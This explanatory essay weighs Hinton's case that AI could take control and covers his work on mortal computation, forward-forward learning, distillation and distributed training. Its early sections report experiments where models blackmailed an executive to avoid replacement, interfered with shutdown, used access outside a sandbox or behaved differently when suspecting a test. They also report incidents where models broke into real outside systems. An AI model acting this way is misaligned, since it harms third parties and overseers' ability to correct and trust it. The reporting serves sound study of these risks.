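LeCun thinks that people who expect machines to seek control confuse intelligence with ambition. He said so long before the Financial Times quoted him as finding it "preposterous" that AI could threaten humanity by design or by default. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek dominance because they are descended from social animals, for whom status meant more food and more offspring, and that an AI has no such ancestors. LeCun often mentions orangutans, which are highly intelligent but mostly solitary, and show little interest in dominating one another.

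Hinton partly agrees, since he too thinks digital intelligence should be less warlike because it did not evolve. But the subgoal argument applies even to a machine with no inherited ambition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this point to LeCun in a 2019 online debate. He said that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, with no survival instinct or interest in dominating anyone, still has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is switched off.

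LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. He said designers would build in further aims, such as deferring to people, and correct mistakes as they found them. In terms of the wedding example, his claim is that engineers will make C large.

This objection is better than the one about orangutans, and it addresses the real disagreement, which is how well people can control what a machine cares about. Hinton could answer it from his own account of neural networks, in which nobody writes C into a network and engineers can only reward the behaviour they want. A model that cares about permission could behave identically throughout training to one that has merely learned to ask when someone is watching. Hinton's recorded response was blunter. He told the Financial Times that LeCun was "being a bit naive".

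### Experiments on models with conflicting goals

When Hinton gave the lecture, there was little direct evidence for or against his argument. Since then, researchers have given models a goal, put an obstacle in the way, and counted how often the models did something they should not.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. In the best-known version, the model handles email for an invented company and has instructions to promote American industry. It reads that an executive with different priorities will replace it that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. The researchers ran this version 100 times with each model and counted how often the model tried to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

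When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, blackmail almost disappeared. Either one alone was enough to bring it back in some models. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then did it anyway. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

However, the researchers had designed the story so that blackmail was nearly the only way for the model to keep its position, and they had given it the email about the affair. A model trained on many thrillers might recognise the plot and continue it. To check for this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test, so it was not simply playing along with an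 obvious fiction. The experiment shows that these models could reason from a goal to a harmful way of keeping control, as Hinton's argument predicts. The rates do not measure how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

Schlatter and colleagues (2025) at Palisade Research ran a simpler experiment, described in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. Models worked through a series of short math problems and learned partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 out of 100 runs. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7.

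Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind found that unclear instructions explain much of this behavior, which could look like an instinct for survival. The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. When they rewrote the prompt to give the shutdown priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. It seems that o3 was mostly trying to finish its work. This fits Hinton's account quite well, since he also argues that the machine resists only because it has something to finish. It also fits LeCun's, since a clearer instruction solved the problem.

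Training has also changed the rates. Anthropic tests its newest models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and checks whether they use passwords or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The newer model is more capable, so the tendency to take extra access does not simply grow with intelligence.

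The improvement is hard to interpret because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether its aims are safe, in 96 per cent of cases. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour outside tests, which is what matters for a superintelligence.

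### When the systems were real

In the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems belonging to outsiders in four incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises. The exercises required the models to break into systems, and Anthropic told them that everything was a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where anyone could have downloaded it.

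Anthropic (September 2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, judged this behaviour misaligned. The models discounted evidence that the surroundings were real and carried on recklessly with their tasks. But the company found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

The models gave more weight to pursuing a goal than to signs that they should stop. In the terms of the wedding example, C was too small. Hinton's argument depends on this condition, and it held in real systems, for models whose developer had tried hard to prevent it. However, the models' task was to break into systems, so they did not discover for themselves that control would be useful. They also did not try to keep what they had gained or resist correction. Anthropic was assessing its own products, though it had little to gain from calling them misaligned.

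Together, the experiments and incidents have made one part of Hinton's argument much more plausible than it was in 2024. Models that pursue goals do sometimes take or keep control that nobody gave them. There is still no good evidence that they do so across many situations as part of a lasting plan, which a takeover would require. The falling rates of this behaviour suggest that developers can reduce it, at least where they can measure it.

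### How likely did he think extinction was?

In a Financial Times interview the week of the lecture, Hinton said that if he were advising governments, he would tell them there was a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, which he thought "a reasonable number". He did not give this figure in the lecture.

In the lecture, Hinton estimated a 50 per cent chance that digital intelligence would surpass people within the same 20 years. If only a superintelligence could wipe out humanity, then his 10 per cent overall estimate means a 20 per cent chance in the futures where one arrives. So even in those futures, Hinton thought it more likely than not that people would survive the period. This is much more hopeful than his remark that people probably could not stop a superintelligence that wanted control. The two views are consistent only if he thought there was a fair chance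 that a superintelligence would not want control, or would not have acted by the end of the period.

In December 2024 he told BBC Radio 4 that the chance of extinction was 10 to 20 per cent within 30 years. News reports treated this as an increase, but the period was longer too. With a constant risk each year, 10 per cent over 20 years is about 0.53 per cent a year, and 10 to 20 per cent over 30 years is between 0.35 and 0.74 per cent. The old figure lies inside the new range. (The risk would not really be constant, since it should be low until a superintelligence exists.)

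His other estimates are often for different outcomes. In a CBS interview in April 2025, he put the chance of AI taking control at 10 to 20 per cent. People might survive a takeover, as many animals have survived under human control. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a machine-generated summary of another talk, gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, which might stop well short of extinction.

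None of these numbers comes from a model or a calculation. In a question session with the AI-testing group METR, Hinton said he tends to be slightly depressive and thinks nobody has a clue, so 50 per cent would be a good number. Because other people think they have some clue, he lowers it to between 10 and 20 per cent.

That is slightly higher than the typical view in his field. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared a month before the lecture. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5 per cent under most versions of the question. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

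## What is mortal computation, and why did Hinton give up on it?

Hinton's forecast that digital intelligence would surpass people rests on a comparison of computers with brains. He had spent years trying to make machines learn as brains do, on cheap hardware that needs very little power. By 2024 he thought that digital hardware, though more expensive, would prove better.

### Immortal computation

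Digital computers keep software separate from hardware. A program gives the same results on any machine that can execute its instructions, so it can move to a new machine when the old one breaks. A neural network can move in the same way because its weights are numbers in a file. Hinton calls this immortal computation, since the network survives the loss of its hardware as long as somebody has a copy of the weights.

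Making a computer do exactly the same thing every time takes energy. A computer represents a number as bits, and each bit is a voltage that is either high or low. Heat makes voltages fluctuate, and no two transistors are identical, so engineers run chips at a voltage that keeps the two levels well apart. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is roughly proportional to the square of that voltage. Halving the voltage would save about three-quarters of the energy, but the chip would make more mistakes. Arithmetic also uses energy. To multiply two eight-bit numbers by the ordinary long method, a chip combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, which takes 64 small operations, and then adds up the results.

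A bank needs this precision because one wrong bit can change a balance by thousands of pounds, but it matters much less in a neural network, which combines evidence from many connections and can compensate for small errors as it learns.

### Multiplying with electricity

In mortal computation, engineers give up exact copying in return for cheaper and more efficient hardware. A voltage represents the activity of a unit, and a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through a component, represents a weight. By Ohm's law,

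current = voltage × conductance

so the component multiplies the two numbers just by carrying current. Suppose two units send signals of 0.2 and 0.1 volts through conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens. The currents are 0.6 and 0.5 microamps. If both components feed the same wire, it carries 1.1 microamps, which is the weighted sum that the next unit needs. The circuit has produced it without representing a single bit.

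A conductance meant to be 3 might be 2.8 on one chip and 3.3 on the next. Hinton proposed leaving such differences in place and letting each chip learn its own weights. If one connection is stronger than it should be, learning weakens it or adjusts others until the output is right. The resulting weights work properly only on that chip, so what it has learned is lost when it fails.

Hinton thinks brains are mortal computers in this sense. In an interview with Radical Ventures, an investment firm he has put money into, he dismissed uploading a mind to a computer as "nonsense", because it would require not just the connection strengths but also all the wiring, the time delays and the exact behaviour of every neuron. He imagined a humbler use for artificial mortal computers, a toaster with the power of GPT-3 that costs a few dollars and runs on a few watts. It would start out "remarkably stupid"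 and gradually learn how its owner's bread behaves.

### How much energy is at stake?

An adult at rest uses about 80 to 100 watts, and physiologists estimate that the brain uses roughly a fifth of that, or 16 to 20 watts. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. That much energy would run a 20-watt brain for more than 7,300 years, or about 370 such brains for their first twenty years.

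The comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because a company can train a model once and then copy it. If it makes 10,000 copies of GPT-3, training takes about 129 kilowatt-hours per copy, which a brain uses in nine months. Running the copies takes more energy, but every brain also uses energy to learn.

Mortality also accounts for only part of the possible energy saving. Ororbia and Friston note that moving data between a processor and separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic on those data. An analog circuit avoids most of this movement because its weights stay where the multiplication happens. But engineers can get that benefit and still be able to copy the weights. In 2023 Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM described an analog chip that stores weights as conductances, which they loaded with weights that a digital computer had already learned.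 The chip's computation isn't mortal, because they could load the same weights into another chip if it broke.

### What mortality costs

One of the two drawbacks Hinton named is that what one device learns can't be copied to another, so each of a billion devices would have to be trained separately. "It's like having a billion toddlers", he told Radical Ventures.

The other problem is that backpropagation needs an exact model of the hardware. The backward pass uses the weight of every connection and the way each unit responds to its input. A digital computer has this information in memory, but nobody knows it exactly for an analog chip, and measuring it all would use up much of the energy the chip was supposed to save.

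Hinton overstated this second drawback when he told Radical Ventures that the model has to be "perfect". In 2014 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn even when fixed random weights carry the error signals back. Logan Wright and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Physical Neural Networks Trained with Backpropagation*, sent signals forward through real optical, electronic and mechanical systems, and used only an approximate digital model for the backward pass. Their systems learned to classify simple data, though they still needed a digital computer for training. Scaling to larger tasks is the harder problem. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, including Hinton, tried random feedback and related methods on ImageNet and found that they did much worse than backpropagation.

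### The forward-forward algorithm

In December 2022, Hinton published *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, his own attempt at a learning method for mortal computers. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network makes one pass on real data and one on false data, and each layer learns to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false data.

For pictures of handwritten digits, the programmer writes a label into the picture itself, using ten pixels of its black border. A picture of a 7 labelled "7" is real, and the same picture labelled "3" is false. Each layer then computes a goodness score G, normally the sum of the squares of its units' activities, and compares it with a threshold θ. As Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write it out, the layer's loss is

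−log σ(G − θ) for real data

−log σ(θ − G) for false data

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the same S-shaped curve as in the 1986 networks. The value σ(G − θ) works as the layer's estimate of the probability that the data are real.

Suppose a layer has three units and a threshold of 3. On a real picture their activities are 1, 2 and 0, so the goodness is 5, the estimated probability that the picture is real is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. On a false picture the activities are 2, 1 and 1, so the goodness is 6, the estimate is 0.95, and the loss is 3.05. Training will therefore mostly change the weights that made the layer active on the false picture.

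Before the activities reach the next layer, the network scales them to a standard length, keeping only their proportions. Without this step, the next layer could just check whether its inputs were large and would learn nothing new. To classify a new picture, the network can try all ten labels and choose the one with the highest goodness.

No error signal passes between layers, so a designer can put a component with unknown behaviour between two of them and the network can still learn. Hinton also thought the method was a more plausible account of how the brain learns. He told Radical Ventures that someone watching a video cannot keep stopping to run the network backwards, and suggested that brains might process their false data during sleep.

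The method did about as well as backpropagation on MNIST, a standard test of recognising handwritten digits. Gandhi, Gala and colleagues (2023), in *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm*, give Hinton's error rate as 1.36 per cent, against 1.4 per cent for backpropagation. When they repeated the experiment, they got 1.37 per cent after 63 sweeps through the data, while their backpropagation network reached 1.16 per cent after 20. The two methods also did about equally well at judging whether film reviews were favourable.

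A harder test, CIFAR-10, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes. Hinton's forward-forward networks mislabelled 41 to 46 per cent of them, and similar networks trained with backpropagation mislabelled 37 to 39 per cent. Both error rates are poor by modern standards because he avoided the usual design for images, which reuses one feature detector across the whole picture. He didn't think a brain could do that.

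Hinton wrote that the method worked well enough on a few small problems to deserve more study. He reported that it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and generalised less well on several of those problems, and he thought it was unlikely to replace backpropagation where power was not a concern.

### Why he changed his mind

At the end of 2022, Hinton still presented mortal computation as perhaps the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts. By early May 2023, he had changed his mind about how computers and brains compare, because his own methods had failed to scale and he had seen from GPT-4 what backpropagation could do in a very large model.

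In the talk transcribed in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, Hinton said that GPT-4 has about a trillion connections and a person has 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 probably knows a thousand times as much. If these figures are right, GPT-4 stores 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a person does. He concluded that backpropagation "may be a much much better learning algorithm than what we've got".

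Hinton gave up the belief that mortal computation would lead to the most intelligent machines. He did not decide that it was impossible or useless, and his Oxford slides still described it as very efficient, according to *Latest Speech by the "Father of AI" Geoffrey Hinton*. He argued that biological intelligence evolved under tight limits on energy and that digital intelligence will surpass it once energy is cheap.

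### Has anything else scaled since?

Later work on forward-forward supports Hinton's view. Wu and colleagues trained language models of five sizes with each method and measured their perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Weights in the model | Backpropagation | Forward-forward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 516 | 3.7 |
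| 16 million | 68 | 313 | 4.6 |
| 30 million | 48 | 275 | 5.7 |
| 51 million | 39 | 256 | 6.6 |
| 124 million | 28 | 258 | 9.2 |

The forward-forward model did not improve at all when it grew from 51 to 124 million weights. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. All the layers change at once, so each learns from inputs that keep shifting. The deeper layers also come to represent different inputs in nearly the same way, so extra layers add little.

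They then tested whether forward-forward was less accurate because it isolated the layers. In a 12-layer image network trained with the method, they grouped layers into blocks and let error signals pass only within a block. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53 per cent when each layer was its own block and 79 per cent when all twelve layers formed one block. Ordinary backpropagation reached 86 per cent. Most of the gap therefore came from isolating the layers, which was the feature that made the method attractive for analog hardware.

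The results for images are more encouraging. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) reports 89 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, although backpropagation still does better on data with more classes. In *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks*, Yousefiramandi (2026) trained a standard image network with both methods and got only 30 per cent with forward-forward, compared with 90 with backpropagation. On a network designed for local learning, forward-forward reached 89 per cent and backpropagation up to 94. So part of forward-forward's poor record comes from testing it on networks that researchers had refined for backpropagation.

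Forward-forward saves no energy on ordinary chips. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) reports that it used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy as backpropagation because it took much longer to train. Any saving has to come from different hardware. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) estimates savings of 10 to 100 times for a version whose units switch on and off at random. But it also reports that forward-forward methods are 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate than backpropagation on CIFAR-10.

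Another method, equilibrium propagation, has gone further. The network settles into a stable state, a small nudge pushes its output towards the right answer, and it settles again. Each connection's weight then changes according to how activity at its two ends differs between the two states. This suits analog circuits, which settle naturally. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) applied the method to the photographs AlexNet became famous for classifying, and *PotentialEP* (2026) used it to train image generators. Hinton's 2022 paper attempted nothing on this scale. Still, the leading language models all learn by backpropagation on digital chips.

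### A theory of living machines

While Hinton was losing confidence in mortal computation, the computer scientist Alexander Ororbia and the neuroscientist Karl Friston were building a general theory around the term. Ororbia had already combined forward-forward with an older theory of the brain in *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023). Hinton saw a computer's mortality as a drawback that came with cheap hardware, but Ororbia and Friston treat it as a possible source of intelligence. They argue that living things behave intelligently because they have to keep themselves going in a changing environment, and that artificial general intelligence may require machines that have to do the same.

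The energy half of their case is sound, subject to the point about memory. The other half has become harder to defend as models with nothing at stake have learned to do more intellectual work. There is also a safety problem. Hinton feared that machines would adopt self-preservation as a subgoal, but a mortal computer in Ororbia and Friston's sense would have self-preservation built in.

### Is backpropagation better than the brain's method?

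Because Hinton could not make brain-like learning scale, he concluded that digital learning is probably better. His evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that backpropagation works better than forward-forward. He ran forward-forward on digital computers, so his experiments compared two learning procedures on the same kind of machine. They did not test analog hardware, and they tested the brain's procedure only if forward-forward resembles it.

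The brain learns with about 100 trillion connections, so its learning method must work at that size. A method that stalls at 124 million weights is therefore unlikely to be the one the brain uses. The method's failure is stronger evidence against Hinton's theory of how the brain learns than against how well the brain learns.

The brain may even do something close to backpropagation. In predictive coding, the theory that Ororbia had combined with forward-forward, each layer predicts its neighbour's activity and adjusts to reduce the error. Beren Millidge and colleagues showed in 2022 that if the activity has time to settle, the weight changes approximate those of backpropagation, although each connection uses only local information. Nobody has established that the cortex learns this way, but if it does, the brain's method would differ from backpropagation much less than Hinton thought.

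The packing argument is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and most of a brain's connections are used for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, which a count of facts leaves out. More importantly, brains and language models learn under different constraints. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two words or word fragments for each of its weights, while a ten-year-old who has heard 100 million words has about a million connections for every word. The model has to store its knowledge compactly because it has so much text and relatively few weights, whereas the child has connections to spare and has to learn as much as possible from each experience.

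By that second measure the brain does much better, since the ten-year-old can talk after hearing a tiny fraction of the text GPT-3 was trained on. Some of the child's advantage comes from evolution, because a brain doesn't start with random weights. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to list the strengths of 100 trillion connections. It can supply a layout, some instincts and a way of learning, and the child has to learn the rest. The child also has sight, touch and people to talk to, so counting words exaggerates the gap, though these advantages probably don't explain all of it.

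Hinton now expects models to need less new data. In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in June, he said a model could reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, then learn from the inconsistency. He thinks this could make language models "hugely smarter without a lot more data". The method should work best in mathematics, where reasoning can expose an error. It will help less with facts that reasoning can't reveal, such as how a new drug affects the liver.

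So backpropagation is better at packing a vast amount of text into a limited number of weights, while the brain is better at learning from little data. Hinton's forecast doesn't require machines to be better at both, because a model that learns far less than a child from each sentence can still end up knowing more than the child if it trains on enough sentences.

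## Why does it matter that digital models can pool what they learn?

A single chip could not process enough text to train a large language model within a human lifetime. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which would take a chip doing 100 trillion operations a second about a century. A thousand such chips, sharing the work perfectly, would finish in about five weeks. Companies divide the work by running many copies of the model at once, giving each copy different text, and combining what the copies learn.

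Hinton thinks the ability to pool what models learn is the decisive advantage of digital hardware. In his slides for another talk, *What Must Humans Focus on in the Era of AI Transformation (AX)*, he wrote that it will make digital intelligence "far superior to our analog intelligence". People can't combine their brains' connection strengths, so they have to pass on knowledge more slowly, through what he calls distillation.

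### Learning by imitation

In distillation, a pupil network learns to produce the same outputs as a teacher network. The pupil doesn't copy the teacher's weights, so the two can differ in size and design. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed the method at Google, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana, and described it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted small networks that behaved like the large, most accurate ones, which were too slow and expensive to serve many users.

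A pupil network could learn from the correct answers alone, but the probabilities its teacher gives to wrong answers are useful too. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good network gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". These probabilities contain information about which things resemble each other, which the correct label, "BMW", does not.

Suppose the teacher's raw scores for the three labels are 10, 4 and 0. A standard formula turns scores into probabilities:

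qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score for label i, qᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all the labels. T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising T spreads the probability more evenly across the labels. Hinton and colleagues call the resulting probabilities soft targets.

| Label | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.75% | 77% |
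| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.25% | 17% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.005% | 6% |

At a temperature of 1, the truck is 55 times as probable as the carrot, but both probabilities are too close to zero to affect the pupil's training much. At a temperature of 4, the difference matters. If one pupil gives exactly the probabilities in the last column and another swaps those for the truck and the carrot, both have a loss of 0.27 when the only target is the label "BMW". Against the soft targets, the first pupil's loss is 0.68 and the second's is 0.79, so training will teach the second that a BMW looks more like a truck than like a carrot.

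In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets (the probabilities the large network gave to each possible digit), it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training pictures. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to pictures of other digits.

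In his slides, Hinton describes human teaching as the same process. A listener's brain changes, making the listener more likely to say what the speaker just said. He also thinks this is how language models learn from people. In his 2023 abstract, he called education "a slow and painful process".

A human pupil gets less from each answer than the pupil network did, because a teacher who says "BMW" doesn't also say how much the car looked like a garbage truck. But good teachers also explain why an answer is wrong and choose the next example to suit what the pupil has misunderstood, which distillation doesn't do. Hinton's comparison fits a toddler learning to talk better than a student following a proof, because the student can check each step instead of imitating it.

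### Averaging what the copies learn

Weight sharing needs no imitation. All the copies start with the same weights. Each processes different data and uses backpropagation to compute a derivative for every weight. All of them then make the same change:

w ← w − η × (1/N) × Σ gᵢ

In this formula, w is one of the weights, η is the step size, N is the number of copies, and gᵢ is the derivative that copy i computes from its own data. Adding up the derivatives and dividing by N gives their average. The arrow means that the result replaces the old value of w.

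Suppose two copies of the one-weight network from the backpropagation example both start with a weight of 0.5. The first copy gets the same input and target as before, 2 and 3, so its derivative is again −4. The second gets an input of 1 and a target of 1.5, so its derivative is (0.5 − 1.5) × 1 = −1. The copies average their derivatives to get −2.5, and with a step size of 0.1 both weights rise to 0.75, so each copy has learned from an example that only the other processed.

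A single network that processed both examples before changing its weight would have made exactly the same change. So Hinton's picture of thousands of agents sharing their discoveries is slightly misleading as a description of training, because the copies are more like one network that can process thousands of examples at once.

The copies have to match because a weight is meaningful only within its own network. For example, a network might have two hidden units whose connections to the output have weights of 1 and −1. A second network does the same job with the two units in the opposite order, so its weights are −1 and 1. Averaging the two networks' weights gives 0 and 0, and the combined network can no longer do the job. Two brains differ far more, since no neuron in one corresponds exactly to a neuron in the other. Analog chips have a milder version of the problem, because the same weight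 has a slightly different effect on each chip.

Distillation can even work better when the two models start with the same weights. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers that, to a person, had no apparent connection to owls. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, but usually only if both had started from the same base model.

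### Is a sentence really 100 bits?

Hinton's slides say that a sentence contains about 100 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. This is a good estimate. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess English text letter by letter. He concluded that each letter carries roughly one bit, because the preceding text makes most letters easy to guess. A 20-word sentence has about 100 letters, so it carries about 100 bits. A computer that stores each character separately would use about 900.

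For a model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, one full exchange of weights or derivatives comes to

10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

or as many bits as 160 billion sentences. Someone who spoke a sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need about 25,000 years to say that many.

According to Stellar Moments' summary of his Hobart lecture, Hinton gave a much lower figure there, a billion bits, which makes sharing ten million times faster than speech. A billion bits would cover only about 60 million weights, roughly as many as AlexNet had, so the figure is far too low for a modern chatbot. His slides have "trillions of bits", which is about right.

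### Bits sent are not knowledge gained

These ratios compare amounts of traffic, and much of the traffic is redundant. A copy that processes 1,000 sentences takes in about 100,000 bits. Its derivatives fill 16 trillion bits, but they can't contain more information about the world than the sentences do. The copy could have sent the sentences instead, and the other copies would have computed the same derivatives.

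Pooling saves the copies work. Among 10,000 copies, each does one ten-thousandth of the processing and gets the benefit of all of it. People have nothing like this enormous advantage, since a person who wants to know what is in 10,000 books has to read them or trust someone's summary. But the advantage is in speed, and measuring it by the number of bits sent greatly exaggerates it.

A sentence can also have a larger effect than 100 bits would suggest. A driver who hears that the bridge is closed changes route because she already knows what bridges are for and where the next one is. Language models can also use a sentence this way while it is in their context. But a model usually has to process a fact many times to store it in its weights, because each update changes them only slightly.

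### Does GPT-4 know thousands of times more than a person?

Lofthouse reports that Hinton told the Oxford audience GPT-4 was already thousands of times more knowledgeable than a human. According to his slides for the other talk, GPT-4 holds this knowledge in "only about 2% as many weights" as a brain has connections. By January 2026 he had made the same claim about GPT-5, with a figure of 1 per cent.

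All the numbers in this comparison are estimates. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each has between 1,000 and 10,000 connections, the total is between 86 and 860 trillion, so Hinton's usual 100 trillion is near the bottom of the range. His figure of 2 per cent implies that GPT-4 has two trillion weights, which is close to the 1.8 trillion in an unconfirmed 2023 leak. In other talks he has said about one trillion.

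Nobody has measured the "thousands of times" figure either, but two estimates allow a rough check. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer calculated from memory experiments that a person retains about a billion bits over a lifetime. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small language models on invented biographies and found that they could store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with two trillion weights could hold four trillion bits, or 4,000 times Landauer's figure.

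So Hinton's claim is reasonable if "knowledge" means facts one could write down. But the calculation gives the model's capacity, and GPT-4 may not have filled it. Landauer also counted only what people could recall or recognise in tests, not skills such as riding a bicycle. A person doesn't need to know most of what GPT-4 knows, such as the population of every town in Peru.

Hinton also writes in his slides that GPT-4 knows so much more than people do because of gradient sharing, the averaging of derivatives. The more direct reason is that GPT-4 trained on far more text than anyone could read. Sharing allowed that training to finish in months.

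### More copies, smaller gains

Adding copies speeds up training only to a point. Each copy's derivatives are a noisy estimate of the best direction to change the weights, because they come from a small sample of text. Averaging them reduces the noise, just as polling more people reduces the error in an opinion poll. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and quadrupling the sample to 4,000 only halves it to about 1.5. Once the estimate is good enough, the derivatives from further copies are mostly redundant.

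Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, measured this for language models with up to 1.2 billion weights. The batch is the amount of data that all the copies together process before each change to the weights. The number of changes, or steps, needed to reach a given level of performance was close to

steps = a + b/B

where B is the batch size and a and b are constants. However large the batch, training needs at least a steps, one after another. Suppose a is 1,000 and b is 10 million. A batch of 1,000 passages then needs 11,000 steps, a batch of 10,000 needs 2,000, and a batch of 100,000 needs 1,100. The first tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as fast, but the second doesn't even double the speed.

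Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size as the largest batch for which training takes at most 20 per cent more steps than it would if doubling the batch always halved the number of steps. The critical batch size hardly depends on the size of the model. With the same amount of data, it was only about 20 per cent larger for a model ten times the size. When the model and the data both grew tenfold, it roughly tripled.

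*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tracked the critical batch during the training of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The researchers continued training from various points in each run with batches of different sizes, and looked for the largest that did no harm. The critical batch was near zero at the start, grew quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents. In Hobart, Hinton imagined 10,000 copies each reading a different part of the internet. With a batch of 4,096 documents, more than half of those copies would have nothing to read. Leading companies train on far more data and can use larger batches, but they face the same kind of limit.

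The limit is tighter when fresh text runs out and a model has to train repeatedly on the same text. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion weights made many passes over the same billion tokens. It did best with batches of 64 passages, although models of similar size normally train with 512 or more. The noise in small batches seems to help by making it harder for the model to memorise particular passages. Min also found that a small batch on fewer chips could beat a large batch on more chips, even with a fixed deadline. But small batches require many steps in succession, and Min extrapolated that a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text could take more than 20 years to reach its best result.

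Pooling is therefore most valuable when there is plenty of new material to divide among the copies. Hinton's argument that digital intelligence will become superior depends on a supply of new material, such as records of what the copies learn by acting in the world.

### Copies in different cities

Copies also have to exchange their results, which is harder when they are far apart. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the largest groups of AI chips, with more than 100,000 each, now need more power and cooling than one data centre can provide. A connection between cities might carry 5 billion bits a second. At that speed, a full exchange of 16 trillion bits takes 53 minutes, and a run with 100,000 steps would spend ten years waiting for data.

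DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, avoids most of the waiting. Each copy trains alone for a number of steps, H, and only then do the copies average their total changes. With M copies, the average is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θₘ)

where θ_old stands for the weights they all started from and θₘ for the weights of copy m after its H steps. If H is 100, total traffic falls to a hundredth. The system could simply move every copy to the average of their weights, but it gets better results by treating Δ as a derivative and adding momentum, the ball-in-thick-liquid method that Hinton used in 1986.

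The copies drift apart between exchanges, and each exchange makes them identical again. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that making them identical may not be necessary. In its experiments, exchanges that only kept the differences between copies small gave results comparable to DiLoCo's, or nearly so. Hinton's copies therefore don't have to be identical at every moment, as long as they stay similar enough for their average to be useful.

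The original DiLoCo still made every copy wait for the slowest, which is a problem when chips break. If a chip fails once a year on average, a system with 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a method that lets the copies continue independently and averages whichever results have arrived. In simulations of a system that size, 16 independent groups spent 86 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 40 per cent for a single group, even when that group could carry on without its broken chips.

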